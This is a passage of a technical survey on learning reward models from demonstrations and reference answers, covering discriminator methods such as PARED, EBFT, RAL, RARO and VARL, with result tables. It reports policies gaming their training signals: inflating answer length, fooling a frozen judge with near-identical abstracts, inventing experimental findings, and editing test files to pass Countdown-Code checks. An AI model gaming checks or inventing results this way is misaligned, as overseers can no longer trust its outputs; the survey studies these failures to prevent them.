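Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, made the method work better by starting from pretrained models, GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa as the discriminator. Pretraining alone was not enough, since SeqGAN with a pretrained model failed to converge. They made three other changes:

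- The discriminator compares a generated text with the human text for the same prompt, instead of judging each alone.
- PPO keeps each update to the generator small.
- Human texts make up 30% of the generator's training batches at first, with a fixed reward, and the share then declines.

Training diverged without PPO, and without the human texts the generator's predictions became far worse. Human judges preferred the full TextGAIL model's story endings to those of GPT-2 trained by likelihood, by 60.5% to 23.4%. They also preferred its sentences built from three given words, by 59.6% to 34.6%. The two models did not differ significantly on image captions or news sentences, which they wrote without a prompt. The prompted tasks called for only about 11 words, so the results provide little evidence about long answers.

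Wu and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator had learned anything about quality. Given a story and two possible endings, it picked the sensible one 79.1% of the time without training on that task. Picking the ending to which the likelihood-trained GPT-2 assigned a higher probability was right 69.6% of the time. This is better evidence than most work on implicit rewards provides, because it tests the reward itself. But a discriminator that started from random weights scored only 51.2%, so most of the ability to judge endings must have come from RoBERTa's pretraining.

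Discriminators now work with much larger models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to imitate GPT-5-Chat, with a discriminator that kept training alongside it. Qwen2.5 consistently did better with this method than with SFT on GPT-5-Chat's answers, and its scores from an automatic judge were comparable to GPT-5-Chat's.

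### Comparing two versions of one model

Sun and van der Schaar worry that a discriminator may learn to recognise writing style when the demonstrations and the other answers have different authors. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a 2-billion-parameter model wrote the other answers, the discriminator can tell them apart by the verbs GPT-4 uses most or by its formatting. A policy trained on that reward would copy these features without becoming more helpful.

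To remedy this, Sun and van der Schaar fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's. The discriminator isn't trained on the demonstrations themselves. Both sets of answers come from the same network, so many irrelevant differences disappear. Instead of training the policy on this reward, they sample several answers from the SFT model and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-*N*.

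The ideal discriminator for this comparison has log-odds of log(π<sub>SFT</sub>/π<sub>init</sub>), by the formula above. Zhang and colleagues used this same log ratio as a reward in Self-Rewarding PPO, and developers can calculate it exactly from the two models without training anything. So if a trained discriminator is a better reward, that must be because it learns the ratio imperfectly. This is plausible, because Razin and colleagues found that separate reward models handle paraphrases better than implicit rewards do. Comparing the discriminator directly with the exact ratio would show whether it is better.

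Sun and van der Schaar tested the method on the two halves of Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts, with demonstrations from GPT-4. They used GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness. Public reward models gave higher scores to answers chosen by this discriminator than to answers chosen by discriminators trained on the demonstrations themselves. GPT-4 then compared the chosen answers with those from two alternatives:

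| Best-of-*N* with the discriminator, against: | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, harmlessness | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Best-of-*N* with a preference reward model, harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| SFT model, helpfulness | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Best-of-*N* with a preference reward model, helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

For harmlessness, the discriminator did better than a reward model trained on human comparisons, and for helpfulness it did slightly worse. This is impressive for a reward learned without comparisons, but GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers, so a discriminator that had learned to favour GPT-4's style would do well. The comparison method can't remove that bias, because the SFT model has learned GPT-4's style too.

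### PARED's eight features

Wiliński and colleagues deal with irrelevant differences in another way. Their method, PARED, shows the discriminator the demonstrations but reduces every answer to eight numbers:

- a score for helpfulness and a score for harmlessness, both from Gemma-3-27B
- the proportions of five topics, which a statistical model infers from the answer's vocabulary
- the length in tokens

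The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products. It has 44 weights, few enough for developers to read, compared with the 22 that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes. It can do no better than chance exactly when demonstrations and policy answers have the same average on all 44 quantities. Like the taxi method, PARED therefore misses every difference that the features leave out, which is both a strength and a weakness.

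The reward is log *D*. After each batch of answers, PARED refits the discriminator, giving half the weight to the original data and half to the policy's recent answers and their matching demonstrations. The policy then trains with a KL penalty, using an algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

PARED needs no new comparisons, but it doesn't learn what is helpful from demonstrations alone, because two of its eight features are judgments from a chat model that was itself trained on human feedback. The demonstrations determine how much helpfulness, harmlessness, length and topic count. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered the same HH-RLHF prompts once for adults and once for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but both shared one policy.

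Before training any policy, Wiliński and colleagues checked how well such a discriminator selects answers. It scored a GPT-5.1 demonstration above an answer from GPT-OSS-20B 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS-20B answers, a judge preferred its choice to a random alternative only 58% of the time, ignoring ties. The 16 answers were often similar, which limits any selection method. The discriminator may also have relied on differences between the two models. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the special instructions for each audience and one without, the demonstration scored higher only 68% of the time.

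### PARED compared with SFT and DPO

The main results are win rates against the model before any of this training. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair of responses in both orders, and the figures exclude pairs on which its two verdicts differed. "Direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator. The last column uses prompts from UltraFeedback and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2.

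| | Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen2.5-3B, 500 demonstrations | Gemma-3-4B, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen2.5-3B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – | 54.2% | – |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | – | 68.4% | – |
| SFT, then direct reward | 73.8% | – | 75.9% | – |

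In the first column, PARED alone is worse than SFT, but PARED after SFT is the best method. It beats direct reward by 12 points, so the discriminator contributed more than Gemma's ratings did. Maximising those ratings after SFT made the model worse. A good answer for a child presumably doesn't have the highest possible helpfulness score, and the demonstrations show the right balance.

PARED's lead over DPO is less certain. DPO here treats demonstrations as better than saved model answers, much as SPIN does. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap, and Wiliński and colleagues did not compare the resulting models directly. PARED also used far more computation. Its policy generated about 80,000 answers during training, which Gemma scored, while DPO made one pass over 4,000 fixed pairs.

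The results in the other columns are mixed. With 500 demonstrations, PARED beats SFT with or without an SFT stage first, but the better choice depends on the audience. For adults, PARED won 68.2% of comparisons on its own and 57.8% after SFT, while for children it won 60.8% on its own and 72.8% after SFT. On UltraFeedback, running SFT before PARED seems to have hurt, though the confidence intervals overlap.

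Gemma's results are the hardest to reconcile with the case for discriminators. SFT on GPT-5.1's answers did not improve the model. PARED did, and the resulting model won 65.9% of direct comparisons with the SFT model, but the gain came almost entirely from the child audience. Direct reward did much better than PARED from both starting points, even though PARED learns a balance from demonstrations and direct reward has none.

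PARED after SFT also did not work as the theory suggests. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the policy's features and the demonstrators'. When PARED started from the original Qwen model, the distance fell from 0.065 to 0.020. When it started from the SFT model, the distance rose from 0.008 to 0.024, even though the win rate improved. This may be because half the discriminator's training weight stays on the original data, so the discriminator still rewards the policy for moving away from its earlier answers after it has matched the demonstrations. Stale samples in SPIN cause the same kind of overshoot.

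All of these results rest on model-written demonstrations, a single automatic judge and one training run per setting. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour a certain style or length.

### Reward exploitation through length

Every learned reward contains errors, and optimisation favours answers that benefit from them. If an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of a high-scoring answer's lead over the mean score is error. Selecting answers by this score is inefficient but still yields better answers than average. Training on the score can do more damage, because the policy may move to unfamiliar answers on which the reward model's errors are much larger. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Stiennon and colleagues' heavily optimised summaries were an example.

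Wiliński and colleagues show how this happened to PARED when they fitted the discriminator once and then froze it. Length had positive weights for both audiences. For adults, the length terms added about 2.4 to the log-odds when an answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, raising the odds that it was a demonstration more than tenfold, though interactions with the other features change the exact figure. The discriminator had not been trained on the answers the policy would write when rewarded for length.

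Starting from the SFT model, the policy did almost exactly this. Its answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator rated a real demonstration as more expert-like than one of the policy's answers only about 8% of the time. The policy's win rate against the original model fell from 79.0% after SFT alone to 58.1%.

Refitting the discriminator largely fixed this, because the policy's long answers became negative training examples. Answer length ended near 648 tokens, and the discriminator's accuracy ended close to chance. The policy trained with the refitted discriminator won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the policy trained with the frozen one. Li and colleagues' RFT experiment trained its reward model only once, so longer training could have led to the same failure. Sun and van der Schaar's discriminator is also frozen,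 but best-of-*N* limits the damage because it can only choose among answers the SFT model writes.

Leaving length out of the features worked about as well as refitting. With the remaining seven features, PARED with refitting won 84.6% of comparisons from either starting point, and the frozen version won 83.2% from the original model and 83.7% after SFT. Refitting was therefore useful mainly as protection against one risky feature. These results also suggest that SFT may not be needed before PARED, since PARED did about as well without it. However, the seven-feature results come from a separate round of judging, and a reward that ignores length might let the policy win comparisons simply by writing longer answers.

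Developers can remove a risky feature only if they know about it. With eight named features, they could find the problem by reading the weights. A neural discriminator that takes the full text as input may also use length, and Wiliński and colleagues note that this happened in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines a discriminator with verifiable rewards. A policy could still learn to exploit a named feature such as Gemma's helpfulness score, because that score is itself the output of a large neural network.

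### Matching features without a discriminator

Developers don't need to train a discriminator if it can only compute a weighted sum of features and the total size of the weights is limited. The weights that best separate demonstrations from policy answers point along the difference between the two groups' average features, so developers can calculate them directly. They can then train the policy to reduce that difference.

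Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, do this in a method called energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT). Their features *f* are internal activations from a frozen copy of the starting model, taken at three depths. These are much richer than PARED's eight numbers, but nobody can read them. For each prompt, EBFT samples *n* continuations and tries to minimise the squared distance between their average features and the demonstration's. This gives continuation *j* the reward

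$$r_j=2\,f(x,\tilde y_j)\cdot f(x,y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j} f(x,\tilde y_j)\cdot f(x,\tilde y_k)$$

The first term rewards a sample for resembling the demonstration, and the second penalises it for resembling the policy's other samples, which keeps the policy from always writing the same thing.

Suppose the features only record whether a bear story is gentle, (1, 0), or funny, (0, 1), and labellers write each kind half the time. The policy writes three gentle stories and one funny one. If the demonstration is gentle, each gentle story gets a reward of 0.67 and the funny one gets 0. If the demonstration is funny, each gentle story gets −1.33 and the funny one gets 2. Averaged over both kinds of demonstration, the funny story gets 1 and a gentle one gets −0.33, so the policy learns to write more funny stories. When it writes two of each, both kinds get 0.33 on average and the policy keeps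 that mix. The reward adapts to the policy automatically, whereas PARED has to refit its discriminator.

Jelassi and colleagues tested EBFT on programming with Qwen2.5-1.5B and on translation with Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved and the COMET score for translation quality, multiplied by 100. Both results are for outputs generated by always taking the most likely next token. The verifiable reward was based on unit tests for programming and on overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) for translation.

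| | Programming, trained on problems with solutions | Programming, trained on raw code | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4 | 47.3 | 64.4 |
| SFT | 48.3 | 50.4 | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward | 53.5 | – | 69.7 |
| EBFT | 54.8 | 54.8 | 72.5 |

EBFT did as well as reinforcement learning without running any unit tests, and it also worked on raw code, which comes with no tests. On programming languages that were not in the training data, SFT lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised it to 52.4%. The gains persisted in larger models. EBFT raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the HumanEval programming test from about 55% to 69%.

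EBFT also beat SFT at SFT's own objective. On held-out programming solutions, the log loss per token fell from 0.338 to 0.289 with SFT and to 0.207 with EBFT. EBFT's objective can include a small SFT term, but EBFT still reached about 0.25 without one. Reinforcement learning with unit tests raised the loss to 0.774. Jelassi and colleagues partly explain EBFT's result by arguing that their rescaled features make its objective approximate a KL divergence over whole continuations. This does not explain why EBFT should generalise better than SFT, which minimises a KL divergence directly. On raw code, EBFT and SFT reached practically the same loss.

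It is also unclear how much the features' meaning matters. Jelassi and colleagues chose activations from the middle of the network because these should capture the content of a text more than its exact words. But performance fell only modestly when they gave the feature network random weights, and using a larger pretrained one made little difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on the policy's own samples with a reward that balances accuracy and variety.

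EBFT is slower than SFT because it has to generate samples, although these were only eight tokens long in training. Its effects extended to longer outputs, but the tests covered only code and translation. Comparing it with PARED on the same assistant prompts would show whether thousands of unnamed features make a better reward than eight named ones.

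## Learning a reward from reference answers to reasoning and writing tasks

The demonstrations discussed so far show the model everything it should write. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, but many datasets contain only answers. A set of mathematics problems may include just the results, and a published poem comes without the poet's notes. Developers can train a model to imitate these answers, but they have no examples of the reasoning that leads to them.

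Take the question 4,827 × 6,391, with the reference answer 30,849,357. SFT on this pair trains the model to write the 3 straight after the question, then the 0, and so on, with no working. A small language model can't do that much arithmetic in one go. The developer would rather have it work through the multiplication first and then give this answer. Write *z* for the reasoning and *y*\* for the reference answer. The probability of the answer, whatever the reasoning, is

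$$\pi(y^{*}\mid x)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)$$

Maximising the logarithm of this sum would be the natural extension of SFT, but the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by letting the model generate any reasoning and scoring the result. Without an automatic checker, the developer has to get the score from the reference answers.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer probable

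The simplest score needs no reward model. The model writes some reasoning, and the developer measures how probable the reference answer has become. Reasoning that contains the right partial products makes 30,849,357 almost certain, so it earns a high reward. The method stays close to SFT, because the average reward is a lower bound on the extended objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y^{*}\mid x,z)\big]\;\le\;\log\pi(y^{*}\mid x)$$

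*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) tested this reward as a baseline for its own method. On DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems with known answers, the reward raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 44.2% to 49.3%, while SFT on the answers lowered it to 42.3%. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, the reward barely raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score, from 2.0% to 2.2%. In poetry, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the original poems rose only from 1.2% to 3.9%.

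These failures make sense because the reward depends on how probable the reasoning makes a single reference answer. In Countdown, the reference answer becomes probable only once the reasoning has found that solution, which an untrained model rarely does. Reasoning that finds a different valid solution gets little reward. The problem is worse in poetry, where a good plan could lead to many good poems but the reward counts only one.

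The baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. Cai and colleagues tried two versions and reported the better one. One version sets a floor on the reward when the answer's log-probability is below −10. Almost any poem has a lower log-probability than that, so all reasoning about it earns the same reward and the model learns nothing.

### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

A discriminator can score an answer that differs from the reference. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) uses one as the only source of reward in a method called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). RAL uses the adversarial loop of the previous section with language models in both roles, and the policy now writes reasoning before each answer. The discriminator, which the paper calls a judge, receives the prompt and one answer but never the reasoning. It outputs A for a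 reference answer or B for a generated one, and the probability it gives to A is the policy's reward.

Bou and colleagues give no reward to answers in the wrong format and exclude them from the judge's training data, so that the judge can't use stray reasoning to tell which answers the policy wrote. When the judge's recent accuracy passes a threshold, usually 75%, they skip most of its updates, because a judge that was always right would score every generated answer near zero and leave the policy nothing to learn from.

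Ye and colleagues' distillation of GPT-5-Chat works in much the same way, except that a stronger model's answers serve as the references.

Using the probability itself as the reward keeps every score between 0 and 1. *Right in the Right Way* works out what this choice optimises. With *p* for the distribution of reference answers and the best possible discriminator *D*\*, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[D^{*}(x,y)\big]=\frac12-\frac14\sum_{y}\frac{\big(p(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big)^2}{p(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}$$

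This reaches its maximum of ½ when the policy's answers have the same distribution as the references.

If every question has one right answer and the references are always right, the best possible judge is a correctness check. It gives wrong answers zero, because they never occur among the references, and right answers 1/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the policy's accuracy on that question. The learning algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers to a prompt, so the updates would be the same as with an exact check. Such tasks are a good test of whether a real judge comes close to the best possible one. But nobody would need RAL for them in practice, since a developer with the reference answer can compare it with the policy's.

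### Results on three checkable tasks

Bou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on three tasks and used the correctness checks only to measure RAL's progress. In the first task, a policy with 0.6 billion parameters had to multiply two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters had to write a Python expression that uses each of three or four given numbers once and reaches a target. In the third, a policy with 8 billion parameters had to work out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for chemical structure. For example, ethanol is written CCO in SMILES, and the correct answer is C2H6O.

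| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Judge's probability × verifiable reward | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |

The figures for multiplication and formulas are accuracies. The verifiable reward for Countdown-Code gives 0.2 to a submission that parses but fails, so the scores in that column overstate accuracy. If all of SFT's submissions parsed, its score of 0.449 means it solved about 31% of the puzzles.

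With a large enough judge, RAL, which learns its reward from examples, does about as well as training on the correctness check, and does better on formulas. However, the confidence intervals overlap on the first two tasks, and RAL trained for longer than the methods that used the check. The judge also tended to score near misses higher than answers that were far off.

When all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same score and the policy learns nothing, whereas a judge can still score the closest one higher. Bou and colleagues suggest that this explains RAL's lead on formulas. It can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the judge's probability by the verifiable reward also beat the verifiable reward alone, although wrong answers score zero under both.

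The larger judges had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other two tasks. Judge size mattered most on Countdown-Code, where small judges stopped helping or made the policy worse. A 14-billion-parameter judge came close to the verifiable reward on that task, and the 32-billion-parameter judge overtook it after 4,000 steps. Developers can discard the judge after training, but during training they have to run a model 19 times the size of the policy.

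A large judge also has some knowledge of arithmetic and chemistry from pretraining, and Bou and colleagues' prompts describe what to look for. The multiplication prompt describes reference answers as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules for a valid solution. So these judges had to learn to apply the standard of correctness in a single token, without reasoning, but did not have to infer it from the examples.

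### How much of the gain comes from room to reason

The gap between SFT's multiplication score of 0.005 and RAL's score combines the effect of learning a reward with the effect of having room to reason. The SFT model learned to write products without intermediate steps, and Bou and colleagues tested it with reasoning switched off, while the RAL policy could write up to 2,048 tokens. The comparison between RAL and the verifiable reward doesn't have this problem, because both policies could reason.

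On molecular formulas, SFT beat RAL by 13 points and the verifiable reward by 27, which fits this reading. Working out a formula mostly means counting atoms, and an 8-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to do that without writing out the steps.

For a fairer imitation baseline, the developer could let the model reason, keep the attempts that end in the reference answer, and run SFT on those. For multiplication and formulas, this requires only the reference answers, and Hou and colleagues' experiments suggest that SFT on a model's own correct reasoning can be very effective. Bou and colleagues did not include such a baseline.

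Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), developed by Cai and colleagues, gives better evidence on this question. Like RAL, it uses prompts and reference answers without reasoning. Its discriminator receives the reference and the policy's answer together, reasons about them, and then either picks the one it judges to be the reference or declares a tie. The policy receives a reward of 1 if the discriminator picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie. The discriminator receives 1 for a correct choice and, in most experiments, 0.55 for a tie, so a tie has the higher expected reward unless the discriminator is more than 55% sure of its choice. The same language model serves as both policy and discriminator.

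The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown and the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath. It also shows the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against published poems, as judged by GPT-5.

| | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT on answers with added reasoning | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
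| DPO with references as winners | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Probability of the reference as reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Verifiable reward | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

Cai and colleagues also varied how many tokens of reasoning the Countdown model could use. SFT scored 40.7% whatever the limit, since it answers straight away. RARO scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, 40.9% with 512, 51.2% with 1,024 and 54.4% with 2,048. A model trained with the 2,048-token limit reached 61.3% when it could use 4,096. RARO is therefore worse than SFT at the lowest limit and clearly better only from 1,024 tokens up. The extra tokens let the model search for a solution, which it could not do if it had to answer immediately. Asked to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6, the trained model worked through 19 failed attempts before it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)).

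Letting the model reason is not enough, though. In the third row of the table, the untrained model wrote reasoning for each reference answer, and SFT then trained on both. This helped on DeepMath but hurt badly on Countdown, and it scored well below RARO on both tasks. The model has to learn which reasoning works, and a reward lets it do so by trial and error.

DeepMath includes worked reasoning, which Cai and colleagues withheld from every baseline because RARO isn't designed to use it. This keeps the comparison even, but it removes the data a developer would most want a model to imitate.

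RARO's advantage over SFT depends on how its discriminator is designed and trained. On DeepMath, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with the full method and 35.7% with SFT. The score fell to 35.9% without the discriminator's reasoning, because the discriminator then called everything a tie. It was 36.9% when the discriminator scored answers one at a time, and 35.4% without the stock of old answers used to train it. RAL's judges score answers one at a time and don't reason, yet they work, perhaps because most of them are much larger.

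RARO's discriminator remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter policy answer each DeepMath problem 16 times and used the discriminator to choose among the answers in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. A discriminator that has learned to compare two solutions can still identify the better one even when the policy's answers have come to resemble the references.

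### Poems and grant abstracts

These methods matter most for writing, where no checker exists. RARO's largest relative gain over SFT is in poetry, from 5.9% to 25.0%. The policy learned to plan before writing, for example by listing the sensory details a poem about a child's memory might include. Training was less stable than in mathematics, and scores rose and fell as the policy and discriminator adapted to each other.

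Bou and colleagues first tested whether a judge can pass on an unstated preference to a model. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model for a plausible research abstract, without naming a field, and used 5,000 biomedical abstracts as the references. After training with RAL, nearly all the model's abstracts were biomedical, and they were about as varied as those it wrote before training.

A comparison run used a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Its prompt said that the real abstracts were biomedical and showed a real one beside each generated one. The policy learned to fool the judge, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, an extreme case of reward exploitation. A judge that kept training would soon have learned to classify abstracts about oysters as generated.

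The main writing test used abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The policy had 32 billion parameters and the judge 235 billion. The policy generated each abstract from the grant's title alone. Evaluators then saw the title with the real and generated abstracts and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, so 50% would mean they were guessing. The human evaluators all had or were working towards a biomedical doctorate.

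| | Five language models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 4% or less | 44% |
| SFT | 4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| RAL | 35% | 55% |

RAL's abstracts fooled the experts about as often as if the experts had been guessing, and much more often than the stronger commercial models' abstracts did. But the policy already beat those models before training, so RAL accounts for only 11 points of its score, plus or minus 9. The experts never saw the SFT model's abstracts, so the evidence that RAL beats SFT here comes entirely from language-model judges, which RAL fooled 35% of the time and SFT 4%. That difference is large, but SFT again had to write without reasoning first.

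Passing for a real abstract is also an odd goal, because real grant abstracts report preliminary findings, and a policy that is given only the title can match them only by making findings up. In one abstract that all five language models and most of the experts took for a real one, the policy claimed that its treatment for kidney injury had outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice, but it had invented both the treatment and the experiment. The judge could not penalise this because it had no results to compare the claims with. Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge, which would at least make such inventions detectable.

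### When demonstrations include the reasoning

If demonstrations contain reasoning, SFT can learn to reason too, which makes the comparison between imitation and reward learning fairer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) studied this case in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called R-AIRL. Their demonstrations were human solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and model-written solutions to questions on medicine (MedReason) and many other subjects (MMLU-Pro).

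The discriminator labels the tokens of a solution as good or bad. Its good examples are the expert's solutions and the policy's solutions that reach the expert's final answer. Its bad examples are the policy's other solutions and expert solutions with inserted errors. Because the policy's writing appears in both the good and bad examples, the discriminator can't succeed just by recognising the policy's style. The reward is the log-odds that a solution is good.

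The accuracies in the following table are averages over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The learned reward is the version that scores only the final token.

| | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| Learned reward | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| Verifiable reward | 88.0% | 53.0% | 74.6% |

Outside GSM8K, the learned reward does no better than imitation. Its large gain on GSM8K may be partly due to poor demonstrations. The human solutions there are terse, so SFT could have taught the models to reason less fully than they already did.

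R-AIRL compares the policy's final answers with the expert's, which is a form of verification, although Fanconi and colleagues present it as a method without a verifier. When the expert is right, this comparison separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, as an answer checker would. With a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, removing the comparison cut accuracy from 56% to 31%. Since the verifiable reward beat the learned one for all three models on all three datasets, a developer who only wants a better policy may as well use an answer checker directly.

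A learned reward also has uses that a check on the final answer doesn't. Fanconi and colleagues used theirs to choose among 16 solutions to each problem, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. They also changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest drop in the reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, that drop came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. They had inserted the same kinds of error into the training examples, so the test provides little evidence about subtler mistakes.

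Scoring every token makes this possible but is risky for training. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% on GSM8K when every token was scored, compared with 85.8% when only the final token counted.

### Combining a discriminator with a verifier

Many tasks have a check that covers only part of what people want. For example, unit tests can show that a bug is gone, but not whether the programmer will recognise the rest of the code. *Right in the Right Way* handles such cases with a method called VARL, which takes prompts, human answers and a check. The reward is zero if an answer fails the check, and otherwise it is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer.

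The first test used 22,000 faulty Python programs with human fixes. With VARL, a 7-billion-parameter model repaired 65% of programs, up from 50%, which was about the same gain as with the verifiable reward alone. Its edits were about as small as a human programmer's, whereas the model trained with only the verifiable reward rewrote whole programs despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

For story writing, a language model's preference between the policy's story and a human one replaced the check. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the preference alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

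The discriminator also reduced cheating. In this version of Countdown-Code, a model can pass by editing the test file, and a tenth of the demonstrations did so. After SFT followed by training on the test result, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, it cheated about 1% of the time, and the share of puzzles it really solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly near the start, but once it became common, the discriminator could recognise it as typical of the policy.

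VARL's discriminator alone did not meaningfully improve accuracy on bug fixing or Countdown-Code, whereas RAL solved most Countdown-Code puzzles with no verifier in training. The difference may come from the amount of training. VARL made a single pass over 15,000 prompts, or about 117 updates, while RAL ran for thousands of updates. RAL's best judge was also far larger than its policy, while VARL's discriminator started as a copy of the policy, and RAL's judge received a prompt that spelled out the rules. A developer who already has a verifier can use it to reward correctness and use the discriminator to learn what the verifier misses.

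## What demonstrations and comparisons each reveal about human aims

Developers who can learn a reward from demonstrations might not need to pay people to compare answers. Whether comparisons are worth paying for depends on what developers can learn from them that they can't learn from example answers.

A demonstration contains far more bits of information than a comparison. If the model gave the labeller's bear story a probability of *e*<sup>−300</sup>, seeing the story conveys about 430 bits, while a choice between two stories conveys at most one. But most of the 430 bits concern the words she happened to use. Her story may be gentle, 400 words long and in the past tense, and nothing in it shows which of these features she cared about. If she prefers a gentle story to a similar but grim one, her choice shows that she cares about gentleness. It also shows what she considers worse, whereas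 her own story is only one example of what she finds acceptable. Real pairs differ in many ways, so it takes many comparisons to isolate what matters.

### Judging what one cannot do

People can also compare attempts at a task that they couldn't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Few people could work its joints well enough to demonstrate one, but anyone can say which of two short clips looks more like a backflip. After 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because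 clips of one or two seconds were confusing to judge.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. A demonstrator has to work out which actions lead to a good result, while a judge only has to recognise a good result and can leave the learner to find the actions. They note an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving it unless the answer comes with an explanation. This exception is consistent with the experiment by Swamy and colleagues in which a reward model stopped helping when summaries were only two words long.

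Leike and colleagues also object that IRL requires people to act out their preferences. It is much easier to ask for coffee at eight every morning than to make it at eight for several days while a machine observes. This objection is weaker for language models, because labellers write demonstrations in order to teach. Their point that demonstrations can hide a person's thinking applies more directly. An expert may solve a problem by analogy with another field, and her written answer may not reveal the analogy.

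### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Imitation trains a policy to match the demonstrators, not to surpass them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed that a policy can surpass them if the demonstrations are ranked. Its method, T-REX, fits a reward to pairs of clips from better and worse demonstrations, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as RLHF, and then trains a policy on that reward. The rankings rule out a reward that is zero everywhere, since it would score all demonstrations equally.

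For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 demonstrations from a game-playing program at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. The table compares T-REX with a form of behaviour cloning trained on the same demonstrations:

| | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |
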